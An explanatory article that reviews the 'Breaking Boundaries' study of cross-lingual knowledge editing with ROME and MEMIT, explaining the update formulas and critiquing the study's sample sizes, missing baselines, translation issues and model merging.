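# Model editing across languages: the "Breaking Boundaries" study from Animesh Mukherjee's group

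## How a fact is edited in a language model, and how the study tested it in eight languages

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes one fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A large language model is trained on text gathered before a cut-off date, and retraining it every time a fact changes costs too much. An editing method computes a small change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The change should give the model a new answer to one question and leave its other answers as they were. Suppose a model names Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, an engineer edits it to name Keir Starmer, and a user then asks the question in Tamil. The Tamil answer will change along with the English one if every language draws on the same record of the fact inside the model; otherwise, the model may still name Sunak in Tamil.

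*Breaking Boundaries* (Banerjee, Halder and colleagues, 2025) tested in eight languages whether edits carry over in this way. Its seven authors include Somnath Banerjee, Rima Hazra and Animesh Mukherjee, whose group produced the paper. The authors posted a preprint in June 2024 and published the paper in April 2025 in the industry track of NAACL, a major computational linguistics conference. The abstract changed a good deal in between. In the preprint, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) wrote that their findings showed "the potential for LLMs to overcome linguistic barriers". In the published version, they wrote of "systemic failures" and of the models' inability to bridge linguistic divides. The main result tables are the same in both versions, and the later reading fits them better, because edits seldom carried over much more than half the time among the European languages and almost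 never carried over to Tamil or Kannada.

### Writing one fact with ROME

The study used two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is based on a hypothesis about which part of a language model retrieves facts. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts that add to the vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, a small network with two weight matrices, processes each token separately.

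In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which of these parts mattered for recalling a fact. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded its internal states. They then added noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer, Seattle. Keeping the noise, they restored one recorded state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 factual statements, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, mostly through the feed-forward parts. Restoring those parts raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

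Based on this evidence, they treated W, the second matrix of a feed-forward part, as a store of keys and values. The key k, which identifies the subject, is the vector that reaches W once the model has processed the subject's name. The value is the vector Wk that W returns, which represents what the model associates with that subject.

Before changing any weights, ROME finds the key, k, and a new value, v*. To find k, it runs the model on the subject's name after each of some 50 short random openings and averages the resulting vectors, so that the key does not depend on one context. It then uses gradient descent to search for v*, a vector that makes the model produce the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalises any shift in how the model completes a sentence like "The United Kingdom is a", so that editing the country's prime minister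 does not stop the model from treating it as a country.

The last step writes the pair into W. Let r = v* − Wk. This is the residual, the gap between the value that the edit requires and the value that the matrix now returns. In the notation of Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, ROME adds to W the matrix

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

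Here kᵀ is the key written as a row. C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys from a large sample of ordinary text (Wikipedia, in the original work), so it reflects which directions the model's other keys use heavily, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number. Multiplying ΔW by k cancels the fraction and leaves r, so the new matrix maps k to Wk + r, which is exactly v*. Of all the matrices that map k to v*, ROME's has the smallest squared error on the pairs already stored. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

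A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let W and C both be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Before the edit, W maps k to (1, 0), so r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1. The update is therefore the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), which gives a matrix with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to I gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which maps k to (0, 1), the desired v*.

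The edit changes what another key returns in proportion to that key's overlap with k. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k, so it still returns (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) used to return itself and now returns (0, 1.4), which is the old value plus 0.6 of r. The Tamil name of the United Kingdom produces its own key, so at the edited layer an English edit affects it only to the extent that its key overlaps with the English one.

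The matrix C makes this overlap count less in directions that other keys use heavily. Suppose that k is (1, 1) and that other keys use the second direction four times as heavily as the first, so that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The key (1, 0) then receives 0.8 of r, and the key (0, 1) receives 0.2. With C = I, each would receive half.

Even within one language, an edit of this kind is narrow. Meng and colleagues found that their edits worked in only one direction: a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. They offered ROME as a way to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical tool for large-scale updating. Verma and colleagues caution that the layer these methods edit is not necessarily where the model keeps the fact.

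### What MEMIT adds

ROME edits one fact at a time, and it breaks down when applied thousands of times to the same model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT for large batches. They used it to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model then gave the required answer to 96.7% of the prompts, compared with 21.0% when they used ROME to write the facts one after another.

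MEMIT gathers the keys of a whole batch into a matrix K and their residuals into a matrix R, then adds R Kᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹ to the weights. C₀ is C multiplied by a number λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives ROME and MEMIT from one objective. According to the paper, the main difference is that ROME imposes the new pair as an equation that must hold, whereas MEMIT fits it by least squares, and this looser condition allows a single formula for a batch.

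MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It computes the state the model should have at layer 8, then edits the layers in order, starting from layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer, because each edit changes the input to the layers above.

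### The four measures and the two tests

Banerjee and colleagues scored each edit on four measures. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt or its translation. After the prime-minister edit, for example, the model should continue "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer". Generalization is the same share for a reworded prompt, such as "The head of the British government is". Locality measures whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, so "The capital of France is" should still lead to "Paris". Portability, the most demanding measure, is whether the model can reason from the new fact to another one, such as by completing "The party of the United Kingdom's prime minister is" with "Labour", which was not part of the edit.

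The authors applied these measures in two kinds of test. In the same-language test, called "each language for itself" (ELFI), they edited and questioned a model in one language. In the cross-language test, called "each language for others" (ELFO), they edited it in one language and questioned it in another. Only the cross-language test shows whether an edit works in other languages, but interpreting it requires the same-language result, because if a Hindi edit fails in Hindi, there is no successful edit to carry over to Tamil.

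### Data, models and scoring

The study sampled about 550 edits from each of two English datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. Each record replaces a true fact with a false one to which the model initially assigns a lower probability, and includes reworded prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects. One of the study's worked examples changes the location of Dent Island Light, a lighthouse, to Belgium. ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is an older set of questions and answers about real-world facts.

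The German, French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil and Kannada versions came from Google Translate. The portability items were questions, which the authors used GPT-4 to rewrite as unfinished sentences. Models trained only to continue text, such as the versions of OpenHathi and Tamil-Llama used in the study, complete sentences more reliably than they answer questions. The editing prompts are also unfinished sentences.

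All five models have about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Background | Languages of the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | General multilingual model | English, German, French, Italian, Spanish |
| TowerInstruct-7B | Built on Llama 2 for ten languages | English, German, French, Italian, Spanish |
| OpenHathi-7B | Focus on Hindi and other Indian languages | Hindi |
| Tamil-Llama-7B | Tamil and English | Tamil |
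| Kan-Llama-7B | Further trained on 600 million Kannada tokens | Kannada |

The authors edited each of the three Indian-language models in its own language and in English. They also combined the weight changes of those three into a merged model, which they tested in English, Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. None of the five original models answered in both German and Hindi, so if their results differ between those two languages, the design cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the models' different training.

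The samples behind some scores also seem to be smaller than 550. TowerInstruct's scores for ROME on CounterFact fit a sample of 550, since the smallest are 0.002, 0.004 and 0.005, or one, two and three successes in 550. But Mistral's ZsRE scores under ROME start at 0.006, 0.013 and 0.019, and these and the larger scores for English edits match fractions of 154. TowerInstruct's CounterFact scores for English edits under MEMIT match fractions of 109. With 109 items, a score near 0.40 has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so small differences between languages in those columns could be due to chance.

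"Breaking Boundaries" reports each score twice, once for exact matches with the expected answer and once for partial matches. Both require the model to produce the answer. Meng and colleagues used a looser test on CounterFact, counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, so the near-perfect figures in the ROME paper are not directly comparable with these scores.

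Matching strings against machine translations introduces its own errors. A foreign name can have several acceptable spellings in Tamil script, but an exact match accepts only the one Google Translate produced. *BabelEdits*, a test set covering 60 languages, was a response to this weakness in earlier cross-language tests, which used faulty translations of names and ignored aliases. Banerjee and colleagues give an example of a question garbled by translation. The English original asked in which country's capital one would most likely hear the original language of Faithless, a band. When it was translated into French and back, the name disappeared and the question became one about "the original language of the original", which no edit could have helped a model to answer. Such faults lower the cross-language scores for reasons unrelated to how the model stores facts, though it is hard to say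 by how much.

### Missing settings and missing baselines

The appendix has one table of settings for both methods and all five models, and the only layer it lists is layer 5. This is normal for ROME. *MEMOIR* (2025), a later editing paper, also used layer 5 for ROME in Mistral, but layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT. The study's table also omits λ, which MEMIT needs and ROME does not. Perhaps the authors listed only ROME's settings and ran MEMIT with its usual ones.

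If the researchers did run MEMIT on layer 5 only, they did not test the full method. For one fact in one layer, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ = I, s is 1 and the edited matrix returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new. The researchers would then have compared ROME with a weaker version of the same update, at least where they edited one fact at a time. The table also sets the option "mom2_adjustment" to false. In ROME's public code, this option controls the weighting by C. Without it, the update is the one in the worked example, with C = I and no special protection for the directions that other facts use most.

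The other omission, which affects more of the results, is that the paper gives no scores for the models before editing. Locality is by definition a comparison of before and after. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME on ZsRE, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated prompts correctly both before and after the edits, so the low score was not a sign of damage. Without the earlier scores, a locality score near zero in Kannada could mean either that the edit did harm or that Kan-Llama never knew the answers.

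Reliability is a more trustworthy measure on CounterFact, because the new answers there are false and a model would rarely produce them without an edit. On ZsRE, the model may already give the new answer before the edit. GPT-2 XL did so for 22.2% of the prompts, and Meng and colleagues measured 26.4% for GPT-J in the MEMIT tests. If the study's ZsRE edits kept the true answers, some edits that seem to transfer from English to Italian or French may be answers that the model already gave in both languages.

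## Edits among English, German, French, Italian and Spanish

An edit made in English usually worked in English, but it worked about half the time or less in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Banerjee and colleagues used ROME to write CounterFact's false facts into Mistral in English, and the edited model gave the new answer to 99.4% of the English prompts. When they translated the same prompts, the rate was 49.8% in German, 46.9% in Italian, 48.7% in French and 57.1% in Spanish. These are exact-match scores, which count any output that contains the expected answer. Partial-match scores also count answers whose spelling is about 80% the same. By that measure, German rises to 56.0% and Spanish to 61.7%, so small spelling differences account for only part of the loss.

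"Breaking Boundaries" does not report the share of edits that work in all five languages at once, which a company with users in all five would need to know. That share is at most 46.9%, the success rate in Italian, and could be far lower. The scores fit a sample of 520 edits, of which 261 failed in German and 276 in Italian. Those failures add up to 537, more than the whole sample, so every edit could have failed in at least one of the two languages. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, about 6% of the edits would work in all five. The true share is probably higher, because an edit strong enough to carry over to German is more likely to carry over to Italian too.

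On ZsRE, edits carried over to other languages less often. Edits made to Mistral in English had a reliability of 0.929 when tested in English, 0.344 in German, 0.312 in Italian, 0.364 in French and 0.390 in Spanish. The table includes both sets of scores alongside those for TowerInstruct and for MEMIT, as well as scores for edits made in German or Italian and tested in English. All are exact-match scores, and the sample sizes were inferred from the decimals.

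| Dataset, method, model | Edits in sample (inferred) | English edit, English prompt | English edit, reworded English prompt | English edit, other four languages: range (mean) | German edit, English prompt | Italian edit, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, ROME, Mistral | 520 | 0.994 | 0.512 | 0.469–0.571 (0.506) | 0.558 | 0.541 |
| CounterFact, ROME, TowerInstruct | 550 | 0.996 | 0.522 | 0.455–0.511 (0.487) | 0.589 | 0.535 |
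| CounterFact, MEMIT, Mistral | 160 | 0.988 | 0.444 | 0.438–0.562 (0.511) | 0.439 | 0.372 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT, TowerInstruct | 109 | 0.954 | 0.431 | 0.349–0.450 (0.402) | 0.355 | 0.407 |
| ZsRE, ROME, Mistral | 154 | 0.929 | 0.812 | 0.312–0.390 (0.353) | 0.382 | 0.314 |
| ZsRE, ROME, TowerInstruct | 208 | 0.875 | 0.620 | 0.221–0.240 (0.234) | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| ZsRE, MEMIT, Mistral | 154 | 0.786 | 0.513 | 0.136–0.227 (0.195) | 0.158 | 0.144 |
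| ZsRE, MEMIT, TowerInstruct | 106 | 0.528 | 0.321 | 0.104–0.123 (0.118) | 0.029 | 0.019 |

### How many edits stand behind each score

Most of the samples in the table are far smaller than the roughly 550 edits reported in the paper. For example, TowerInstruct's smallest non-zero score on CounterFact under MEMIT is 0.009. If that score represents one success, the sample had between 106 and 117 edits, since only those sizes give a fraction that rounds to 0.009. The other scores for English edits narrow the size to 109; the reliability of 0.954 is 104/109. The samples for German and Italian edits seem to be of similar size.

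With 520 edits, the 95% margin for a score near 0.5 is about 0.04 either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/520)), less than half the margin with 109 edits. TowerInstruct scored higher in French than in Italian under MEMIT, 0.450 against 0.349, but that is a difference of only 11 edits, which is weak evidence for ranking the two languages. Comparing the two editing methods on CounterFact is also risky, because the MEMIT scores seem to come from less than a third as many edits as the ROME scores, and those edits may be easier or harder on average. On ZsRE with Mistral, where the samples match, MEMIT did worse than ROME even in English (0.786 against 0.929). That would be unsurprising if the researchers ran MEMIT on layer 5 alone.

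The scores also don't show that edits transfer more easily in one direction. With ROME on CounterFact, German edits to Mistral worked in English more often (0.558) than English edits worked in German (0.498), and Italian edits likewise worked in English more often than the reverse. With MEMIT, English edits worked in German and Italian more often than the reverse. The lowest scores in the table are best read alongside the same-language results. Only 2.9% of TowerInstruct's German ZsRE edits under MEMIT worked in English, but only 25% had worked in German.

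### Translation compared with rewording

A translated prompt differs from the edited one in wording as well as language, and ROME edits are sensitive to wording even within English. On CounterFact, Mistral gave the new answer to 51.2% of the reworded English prompts and, on average, 50.6% of the translated ones. TowerInstruct's figures under ROME are nearly as close. On this dataset, translating a prompt into another European language therefore reduced an edit's success about as much as rephrasing it in English. On ZsRE, however, 81.2% of Mistral's English edits survived rewording and 35.3% survived translation.

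How each dataset obtained its rewordings may explain some of this. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact's rewordings from templates that people had written for each relation. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow by editing "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The test then uses "Gazi University is headquartered in", which recasts the whole sentence. The edited model also has to override the true answer, since the new one is always false. ZsRE's original records are questions with true answers, such as "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", which is reworded as "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, attribute these rewordings to back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back again, but De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021),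 in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, call them human-generated. Either way, the rewording is still a question, and its form may cue the edited answer.

An edit can fail about as often when the prompt is reworded in English as when it is translated. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) took facts that had been successfully edited as ZsRE questions and tested them as unfinished sentences. The model failed to give the new answer 70% of the time. For example, after an edit that set Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, the model continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. The success rate of about 30% is close to Mistral's on ZsRE after translation, although the two experiments were not matched.

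ZsRE's translated answers also seem to be harder for the models to produce. When Banerjee and colleagues edited Mistral with ROME in each of the four other languages and tested it in the same language, mean reliability was 0.83 on CounterFact and 0.52 on ZsRE. English edits tested in those four languages scored 61% as high as the same-language edits on CounterFact and 67% as high on ZsRE. Mistral's lower raw score on ZsRE therefore does not show that its edits transferred less well there. For TowerInstruct, the same calculation gives 58% and 48%, so some of its drop may be a real loss in transfer. These ratios are rough because the model may already have produced some of the ZsRE answers before the edit.

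The effects of translation and rewording also appear to compound. When a prompt was both translated and reworded, Mistral's mean score on CounterFact was 0.253. Rewording in English left 52% of the original successes, and 52% of the translation score of 0.506 is 0.261, close to that mean. Under ROME, the same calculation comes within 0.03 of the published mean for both models and both datasets. Rewording thus seems to reduce success by about the same proportion in a second language as in English, which suggests that wording alone does not explain the loss from translation.

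That loss might be larger if names were less alike across these languages. "Glasgow" is spelled the same in all five, so an edit that makes the model produce the English string can pass the German test without changing how the model handles German place names. "Belgium" is a harder test because it becomes "Belgien" in German and "Belgio" in Italian. The paper does not score names with shared spellings separately from names whose spellings differ.

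### Whether an edit disturbs the other languages

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that an edit in one language "might unexpectedly alter model behavior in another language". The evidence for this would have to come from locality, the measure that covers unrelated prompts. Locality was low everywhere, at between 0.20 and 0.33 for Mistral after English ROME edits on CounterFact. But changing the language of the edit moved Mistral's score by less than 0.04 in all five test languages. Its English score was 0.327 after English edits and between 0.346 and 0.365 after edits in the other four languages. Its German score was 0.208 after German edits and between 0.227 and 0.243 after edits in the others.

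Mistral's English score was highest, at 0.365, after German edits, so these tables do not support the claim that German edits particularly harmed its English. The claim may still be true. Edits in every language could also have lowered the English score uniformly, which would leave the same pattern. Ruling that out would require the scores from before editing, which are missing.

The ZsRE scores are even more regular. After ROME edits in any of the five languages, Mistral's locality was 0.000 in English and Italian and 0.013 in German and French. With about 154 prompts, 0.013 means two correct answers. Most likely, the edits made little difference and the unedited model would have scored about the same.

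The prompts make low scores likely. ZsRE takes its unrelated questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. One is "When did the wave hill walk off end", with the set answer "16 August 1975", so a model that gives only the year, or puts the month first, fails. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without editing it. Another language model judged that only about 33% of its responses agreed with the set answers. Even on the questions where they agreed, the model's preferred tokens matched the whole set answer only 0.5% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues use a looser test, accepting the answer anywhere in the output, so Mistral's unedited score may not have been as low. Still, the result shows that locality can be close to zero without any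 edit. Liu and colleagues instead propose comparing a model's outputs before and after the edit.

Single edits have usually had little measured effect on other facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports very high locality after single edits for almost every method it tested. CounterFact's locality prompts are meant to be difficult because they ask about neighbouring subjects with the same true answer, such as other organisations based in Ankara. Even so, when Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), the share of these prompts for which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the new one fell only from 75.7% to 73.4%. Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison can miss damage, because it detects a change only if that particular new answer becomes more probable than the true one.

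The paper also wrongly interprets low locality in German as a sign of difficulty with "different locales within the German language", although it defines locality in terms of unrelated inputs, not regional varieties.

### Portability and the second fact

Portability scores were close to zero in most of the European tests. After English ROME edits on CounterFact, Mistral scored 0.133 in English and between 0.013 and 0.029 in the other four languages. TowerInstruct scored 0.005 in English, or about three successes in 550, although its edits had worked as reliably in English as Mistral's. Its developers built it for translation-related tasks, so it may be worse at the reasoning these prompts require. The paper's appendix wrongly gives 0.095, Mistral's score in English, as both models' portability in Italian after Italian edits. The paper's table shows 0.021 for Mistral and 0.019 for TowerInstruct.

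A model can fail such a prompt even when the edit has worked, because it also needs a second fact that the edit did not supply. Suppose a model is edited to say that Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan, then asked which city he lived in as an undergraduate. To answer correctly, it must also have learned that the university is in Ann Arbor. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write portability questions for both datasets and kept only those based on facts that two older models, GPT-J and T5-XL, appeared to have learned. If Banerjee and colleagues drew their questions from that collection, as the form of the questions suggests, nobody had checked whether Mistral or TowerInstruct had learned the second fact, in English or any other language.

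A model may be unable to work out the answers to some of the questions. One of the examples that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 as a guide changes Armand Trousseau's field of work to jazz. The question is whom the members of his college band were all fans of, and the expected answer is "Miles Davis". In another example, the expected answer to the Humphrey question is "Ann Arbor in Michigan State", so "Ann Arbor" would be marked wrong under exact match. To measure how much of the reasoning still works when the language changes, researchers would need to ask the unedited model for the second fact in each language, and score only the edits for which it gave that fact correctly.

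## Edits in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada, and in a merged model

After Banerjee and colleagues wrote CounterFact's false facts into Tamil-Llama and Kan-Llama in English, the models gave the new answer to at most 1% of the prompts in Tamil or Kannada, compared with about half in German or French. But edits made in Tamil and Kannada often failed too. The table gives exact-match reliability on CounterFact for the three specialised models and the merged model, with the language of the test prompts in the first column.

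| Language and specialised model | Method | Same-language edit | English edit | Merged model, same-language edit | Merged model, English edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, OpenHathi | ROME | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Hindi, OpenHathi | MEMIT | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Tamil, Tamil-Llama | ROME | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tamil, Tamil-Llama | MEMIT | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
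| Kannada, Kan-Llama | ROME | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kannada, Kan-Llama | MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### What the Tamil and Kannada failures show

A failed cross-language test is evidence against transfer only if the English edit worked in English and the model can give an edited answer in the other language. The same-language test checks the second condition, and Tamil-Llama under MEMIT comes closest to meeting it. The model gave the new answer to 48% of the Tamil prompts after Tamil edits and to 1% after English edits. Among the European languages, English edits scored roughly 60% as high as same-language edits on CounterFact. At that rate, they would have scored about 29% in Tamil under MEMIT and 13% in Kannada under ROME, but they scored 1% in both cases.

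The comparison is much less informative where same-language edits rarely work. On ZsRE, Kannada edits under MEMIT had a reliability of 0.05 in Kannada. At the European rate, English edits would score 0.03, so the reported score of 0.00 is lower by only about three answers in a hundred.

The first condition is harder to check, because "Breaking Boundaries" does not report how English edits to Tamil-Llama or Kan-Llama performed in English. After English edits with MEMIT, the merged model, made from these models, gave the new answer to 95% of English prompts. English edits to the specialised models therefore probably worked in English too, and the Tamil result is reasonable evidence that they did not carry over to Tamil.

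The editing settings are a more likely cause of OpenHathi's ROME score of 0.02 in Hindi than poor comprehension of the language. "Breaking Boundaries" takes the score as a sign of "almost no comprehension of the language nuances", but the same model scored 0.45 in Hindi with MEMIT, so it could follow many of the prompts and write the answers. The researchers had switched off the weighting by C, so ROME may have disturbed other tokens in the prompt or the answer. MEMIT also scored four times as high as ROME in Tamil, which makes it less likely that the researchers ran MEMIT as just a weaker version of the same one-layer update.

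### The one apparent success, from English to Hindi

OpenHathi's score of 0.56 after English edits with ROME is the only sign of transfer to an Indian language, and Banerjee and colleagues call it "quite good". The score is hard to reconcile with other results, because ROME edits made in Hindi almost never worked in Hindi, and English edits made with MEMIT scored only 0.02.

OpenHathi's training makes some transfer of edits between Hindi and English plausible. Its developer, Sarvam AI, first trained the model to translate paragraphs between the two languages, then on text whose sentences alternated between them (*OpenHathi Series*, 2023). To predict an English word in such a text, the model has to use the Hindi sentence before it. Sarvam AI expected this to bring the two languages closer together inside the model. But the training doesn't easily explain why an edit made in Hindi would fail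 when tested in Hindi, while one made in English succeeds.

The locality scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the researchers accidentally tested OpenHathi's ROME edits on English prompts. OpenHathi's locality under ROME was 0.31 after Hindi edits and 0.26 after English edits, but under MEMIT it was 0.02 and 0.03. The merged model's locality under ROME was between 0.33 and 0.36 on English prompts and 0.01 on Hindi ones, so OpenHathi's ROME scores look like English results. Such a mistake would explain both odd reliability scores, because a Hindi edit would seldom work in English and an English edit often would.

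This is an inference, and two facts count against it. Partial matching raises the 0.56 to 0.66, but it raises the merged model's score on English prompts only from 0.73 to 0.75. The pattern is also absent from the ZsRE scores, where OpenHathi scored 0.03 after English edits with ROME, far below the merged model's 0.29 on English prompts, so the mistake would have to be confined to CounterFact.

Alternatively, OpenHathi's ROME results may have been swapped between the same-language and cross-language tables. Hindi edits would then have scored 0.56 in Hindi, or 0.66 with partial matches, close to MEMIT's 0.45 and 0.60. English edits would have scored 0.02 in Hindi under both methods, much as they did in Tamil. However, a swap would not explain the high locality.

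If either mistake occurred, the evidence of transfer from English to Hindi is invalid. The model's raw outputs would show whether the researchers used English prompts, because Hindi and English have different scripts. The paper links to a public code repository, but without those outputs, the 0.56 result is too doubtful to count as a success.

### How TIES merges three models

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether one model could combine the abilities of all three. They used TIES, which *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced for models fine-tuned from the same starting point. For each model, TIES computes a task vector by subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights. Adding one task vector to the starting weights recovers that model. Adding several can combine the models' skills, but the changes may also cancel each other out.

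TIES first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and sets the others to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Finally, it multiplies that average by a scaling factor and adds the result to the starting weight.

Suppose that, after trimming, the Hindi vector changes a weight by +0.5, the Tamil vector by +0.3 and the Kannada vector by −0.6. The sum is positive (+0.2), so TIES discards the negative Kannada change, even though it is the largest of the three, and averages the other two to get +0.4. A plain average of all three would be about +0.07, which would nearly erase the Hindi and Tamil changes.

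Merging usually lowers performance somewhat. When Yadav and colleagues merged versions of T5-Large, an older language model, the separate models averaged 88.8 on their tasks and the merged one 76.9. According to *Model Merging* (2026), TIES gets worse as the number of tasks grows. But the drop in Tamil under MEMIT, from 0.48 to 0.01, is far larger than one would expect from these results.

### What went wrong in the merged model

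Edits to the merged model worked far better in English than in the Indian languages. In English, reliability was 0.73 with ROME and 0.95 with MEMIT on CounterFact, and 0.29 and 0.59 on ZsRE. The highest reliability in the Indian languages was 0.07, for Hindi edits tested in Hindi with MEMIT. The merged model did worse than the specialised models in all twelve same-language comparisons (three languages, two methods and two datasets). Edits made in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada failed in their own languages, so there was little to carry over to English, where they also failed.

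"Breaking Boundaries" attributes these results to the model's inability to generalise across languages, but that cannot explain why a Tamil edit failed in Tamil. The merge may have damaged the model's Tamil, possibly because the three vocabularies differ.

A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can read and write, and its first and last layers each have one row of weights per token. The developers of all three models added tokens for their own language to Llama 2's 32,000. Balachandran (2023), in *Tamil-Llama*, added 16,000, for a total of 48,000. A copy of OpenHathi's configuration file, which AshishK posted as *HindiModel / config.json*, lists a vocabulary size of 48,064. Banerjee and colleagues give 49,420 for Kan-Llama, but Analytics India Magazine, in *Kannada Llama Finally Arrives*, gives 48,000.

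TIES combines weights position by position, so it cannot be applied directly to layers with different numbers of rows. Making the layers the same size would not solve the problem, because row 40,000 would stand for a Hindi token in OpenHathi and a Tamil token in Tamil-Llama. Llama 2 also has no row 40,000 to subtract from either.

"Breaking Boundaries" does not explain how the merge handled the models' added tokens. It may have kept only the 32,000 shared rows. The merged model would then have had to represent many Tamil characters as three or four byte tokens each, although Tamil-Llama had learned its Tamil mostly from the added tokens. Or the merge may have kept one model's added tokens, which would have hurt the other two languages. English would have suffered less in either case because its tokens are among the shared rows. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess.

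The description of the models in "Breaking Boundaries" raises further questions about the merge. The paper says the task vectors came from instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to follow requests. But the versions of OpenHathi and Tamil-Llama it names are base models, and Sarvam AI's model card, *OpenHathi 7B Hi v0.1 Base*, warns that OpenHathi is "not meant to be used as is". "Breaking Boundaries" also says OpenHathi uses "hybrid partitioned attention", whereas the model's configuration file lists the ordinary Llama architecture. A different architecture would have made merging even harder.

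"Breaking Boundaries" reports no test of the merged model before editing, which would have shown whether it could still write Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. On CounterFact, the merged model answered between 11% and 13% of the unrelated Kannada prompts correctly, compared with 2% to 3% for Kan-Llama, so it could produce some correct Kannada answers even though edits did not work. These locality scores also contradict the paper's statement that merging improved locality in neither dataset. In Hindi and Tamil, locality was between 0.01 and 0.03, too low to show whether the model had lost the language or was merely hard to edit.

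### Possible explanations

Banerjee and colleagues describe the Indian languages as low-resource and call for more linguistic diversity in model training. The languages' rich word forms and the use of models designed mainly for English may also have contributed to the poor results. The study does not test these possible causes separately.

Balachandran notes that 89.7% of Llama 2's training text was English, while Hindi, Tamil and other under-represented languages together made up less than 0.21%. But this scarcity does not explain the differences among the specialised models. Balachandran trained Tamil-Llama on 12 gigabytes of Tamil text, and Kan-Llama's developer used about 11 gigabytes of Kannada, yet same-language edits under MEMIT scored 0.48 in Tamil and 0.14 in Kannada, while under ROME, Kannada did better.

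An English-first design shows most clearly in how a model splits words into tokens. Sarvam AI, in *sarvam 1 v0.5*, reports that Llama 3.1 averages 1.24 tokens per English word and 14.95 per Kannada word. The added vocabularies had already reduced this problem in the specialised models. Tamil-Llama, for example, uses 20% to 25% as many tokens for Tamil text as Llama 2. If the merge discarded the added tokens, inefficient splitting is therefore a better explanation for the merged model's failures than for those of the specialised models.

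Inflection can lower a score even when an edit has worked. In Tamil, "Belgium" is "peljiyam", but "in Belgium" is "peljiyattil". An answer of "peljiyattil" fails an exact match because it does not contain "peljiyam", and the two words differ too much to count as a partial match. Partial matching does raise Tamil's same-language score under MEMIT from 0.48 to 0.59. It raises Mistral's German score under ROME by about as much, from 0.83 to 0.96, so near misses also occur outside Indian languages.

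Word order may also matter. The English prompts stop where the answer belongs, as in "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". In Hindi, the full sentence would end with "Glasgow mein hai", literally "Glasgow in is". If Google Translate turned the unfinished English sentence into a Hindi one ending in "mein hai", the answer would belong before those words, not after them. Tamil and Kannada also usually put the verb last. Native speakers could check how many of the prompts have this problem.

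The error analysis in "Breaking Boundaries" does not help to choose among these explanations. It is a table of ten categories: lexical, syntactic, semantic and cultural ambiguity, and errors in translation, name recognition, idioms, sound or spelling, word form and social usage. The table gives no counts, so it doesn't show which problems were common. All its examples come from English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, although the worst results were in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

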